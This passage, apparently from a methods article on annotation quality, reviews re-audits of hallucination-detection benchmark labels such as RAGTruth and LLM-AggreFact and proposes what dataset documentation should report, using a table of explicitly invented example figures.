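| PAWS, paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

Across the four samples, experts overturned 84 of 640 labels, or 13%. The true error rate is probably higher, because nobody rechecked the 458 labels that the models agreed with. If 3% of those were wrong, the total would rise to about 15%. Rechecking a small random sample of the undisputed labels would have provided an estimate of their error rate.

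The corrections changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth. But GPT-4 was one of the four models whose answers were used to select labels for rechecking. Any correction moved the label towards these models' combined answer, so the four models' scores were likely to rise. GPT-4o, which was not among the four, improved by a similar amount, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole change.

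Seo and colleagues rechecked 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Four language models judged each one, and three automatic checks filtered out cases where the models disagreed with the label but reasoned poorly. Pairs of researchers examined the remaining 344 examples and found that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of the full set), 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%) and the models were mistaken in the other 68. In one ambiguous example, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

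After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth out of nine models. Examples labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, while those labelled supported rose from 872 to 897. This suggests that over-marking was more common than under-marking in these datasets. However, the reviewers read the models' reasoning before deciding, so a persuasive argument may have influenced them.

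By contrast, re-annotating part of RAGTruth increased the number of marked errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGTruth++, in which two people independently re-annotated 408 examples and the number of error spans rose from 86 to 865. Missed errors alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold increase, so the new annotators may also have applied a stricter standard or divided errors into more spans.

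For a second version, RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues had a language model check all 2,675 examples in RAGTruth's test data. It disputed 1,546 of them (58%). After two of the researchers reviewed these, the test data had 1.68 times as many answers labeled erroneous as before. They also inspected a random 70 of the undisputed examples and reported over 98% accuracy, which means at most one mistake. With one mistake in 70, the true error rate could be as high as 7.7%, or about 87 of the 1,129 undisputed examples.

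Seo and colleagues' review included 100 RAGTruth examples. It removed seven as ambiguous but hardly changed the balance of labels, leaving the number of supported examples at 50. Their sample excluded statements that were hard to verify, which may partly explain why their results differ from Yu and colleagues'. A re-audit's result depends heavily on what its reviewers count as an error, so its guidelines matter as much as the original dataset's.

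Other studies suggest that label errors are common. Huang and colleagues judged that 32 of 36 disagreements between their fact-checking agent and older labels probably reflected noise in the labels. But researchers often have to use published labels without checking them. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of automatic detectors, lists as a limitation its assumption that the human labels in LLM-AggreFact, a large collection, were highly accurate. Seo and colleagues took 11 of their 14 datasets from the same collection.

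### What the documentation should state

Users can judge a dataset's labels only if its creators report how they checked them. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets and rated the quality management in 30% of them as subpar. Mistakes in calculating agreement and error rates were common. The table uses invented figures to show what a useful record of these checks might contain.

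| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attention checks and pass rule | Two planted errors and two clean texts per worker; a pass requires three correct out of four, with any category accepted |
| Pass rate | 88 of 120 workers (73%) |
| Results before and after exclusion | 31% of outputs flagged with all workers, 24% without those who failed |
| Audited precision | 58 of 97 randomly chosen marks were real errors (60%; 95% interval 49% to 70%) |
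| Missed errors | 12 of 400 unmarked statements contained an error (3%; interval 1.6% to 5.2%) |
| Source lengths | Median 850 words, longest 4,200; precision 70% for sources under 1,000 words and 45% for longer ones |

The pass rule needs this much detail because small differences can change its meaning, as with the hotel study's unclear rule about categories.

Reporting results before and after exclusion shows how much the results depend on the exclusion rule. If the ranking of two models changes when workers who failed the checks are removed, users should treat the ranking with caution. If too few annotations remain to calculate the second result, the documentation should say so.

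A report of audited precision should state how many marks the auditors checked, how they chose them, and whether they could see the original labels. It should also give the rate of missed errors, because a single agreement score can hide whether annotators mark too much or too little, as *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* points out. Dataset creators can also publish the accuracy of individual annotators, as *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* does for the end of its training rounds.

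Source lengths help users decide whether the audit applies to their work. In the example, someone who plans to test a detector on long documents should expect more than half of the marks to be false, even though overall precision is 60%.
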